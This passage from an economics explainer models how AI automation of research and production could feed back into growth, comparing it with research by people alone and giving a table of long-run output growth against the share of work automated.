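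Complementary tasks provide another explanation. When θ is below one, a machine that becomes very cheap makes up a small part of total costs, so further improvements to it matter less. Automating new tasks raises the machines' share of costs. Jones and Tonetti cite work by Benjamin Jones and Liu showing that these two effects can cancel out, which keeps growth steady even though automation is continuing and far from complete. The model of Davidson and colleagues cannot reproduce this history because it assumes that θ is one, which means the machines' share never shrinks.

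The loop could also have passed the threshold unnoticed, because growth speeds up very slowly just above it. This is hard to rule out, but TFP growth has slowed, so there is no positive evidence for it.

### Compared with research by people alone

The usual alternative is a model in which only people do research, and research effort grows no faster than the population. With the same values of r and a population that grows by 1 per cent a year, TFP would grow by 0.32 per cent a year, output by about 1.5 per cent and output per person by about 0.5 per cent. Living standards would double every 130 years. Chips would improve by 5 per cent a year, compared with 35 per cent under Moore's law, which depended on research effort growing several times as fast as the population.

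Automation changes these rates long before it makes growth explosive. Each pass through the loop returns a fixed fraction of the one before, and the passes add up. If AI takes over the same share f of work everywhere, long-run output growth works out at:

1.53% × (1−f) ÷ (1 − 7.53f)

| Share of work AI takes over everywhere | Strength of the loop | Long-run growth of output per year |
|---|---|---|
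| None | 0 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 0.38 | 2.3% |
| 8% | 0.60 | 3.6% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 5.6% |
| 12% | 0.90 | 14% |
| 13.3% or more | 1 or more | No steady rate |

Reaching half of the automation needed for an explosion adds less than 1.5 percentage points to growth, and most of the increase comes just before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues put the share that doubles output growth at 8 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent in the simplified calculation here. Near the threshold, the economy would also take a very long time to reach its long-run growth rate, so 12 per cent automation would not bring 14 per cent growth within a few years.

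Korinek also worked on Anthropic's economic scenarios, which give a very different result. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6 per cent to the level of technology by 2030, partly because research effort grows only as fast as GDP. In the combined-loop model, research effort grows with AI labour, which multiplies much faster than GDP, and the analysis has no time limit.

The steepness near the threshold also makes it hard to predict which path an economy is on. With 12 per cent automation, lowering r for chips from 5 to 4 reduces long-run growth from 14 to about 6 per cent a year, and estimates of r are far too imprecise to distinguish these cases. Ord adds that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may rise or fall later.
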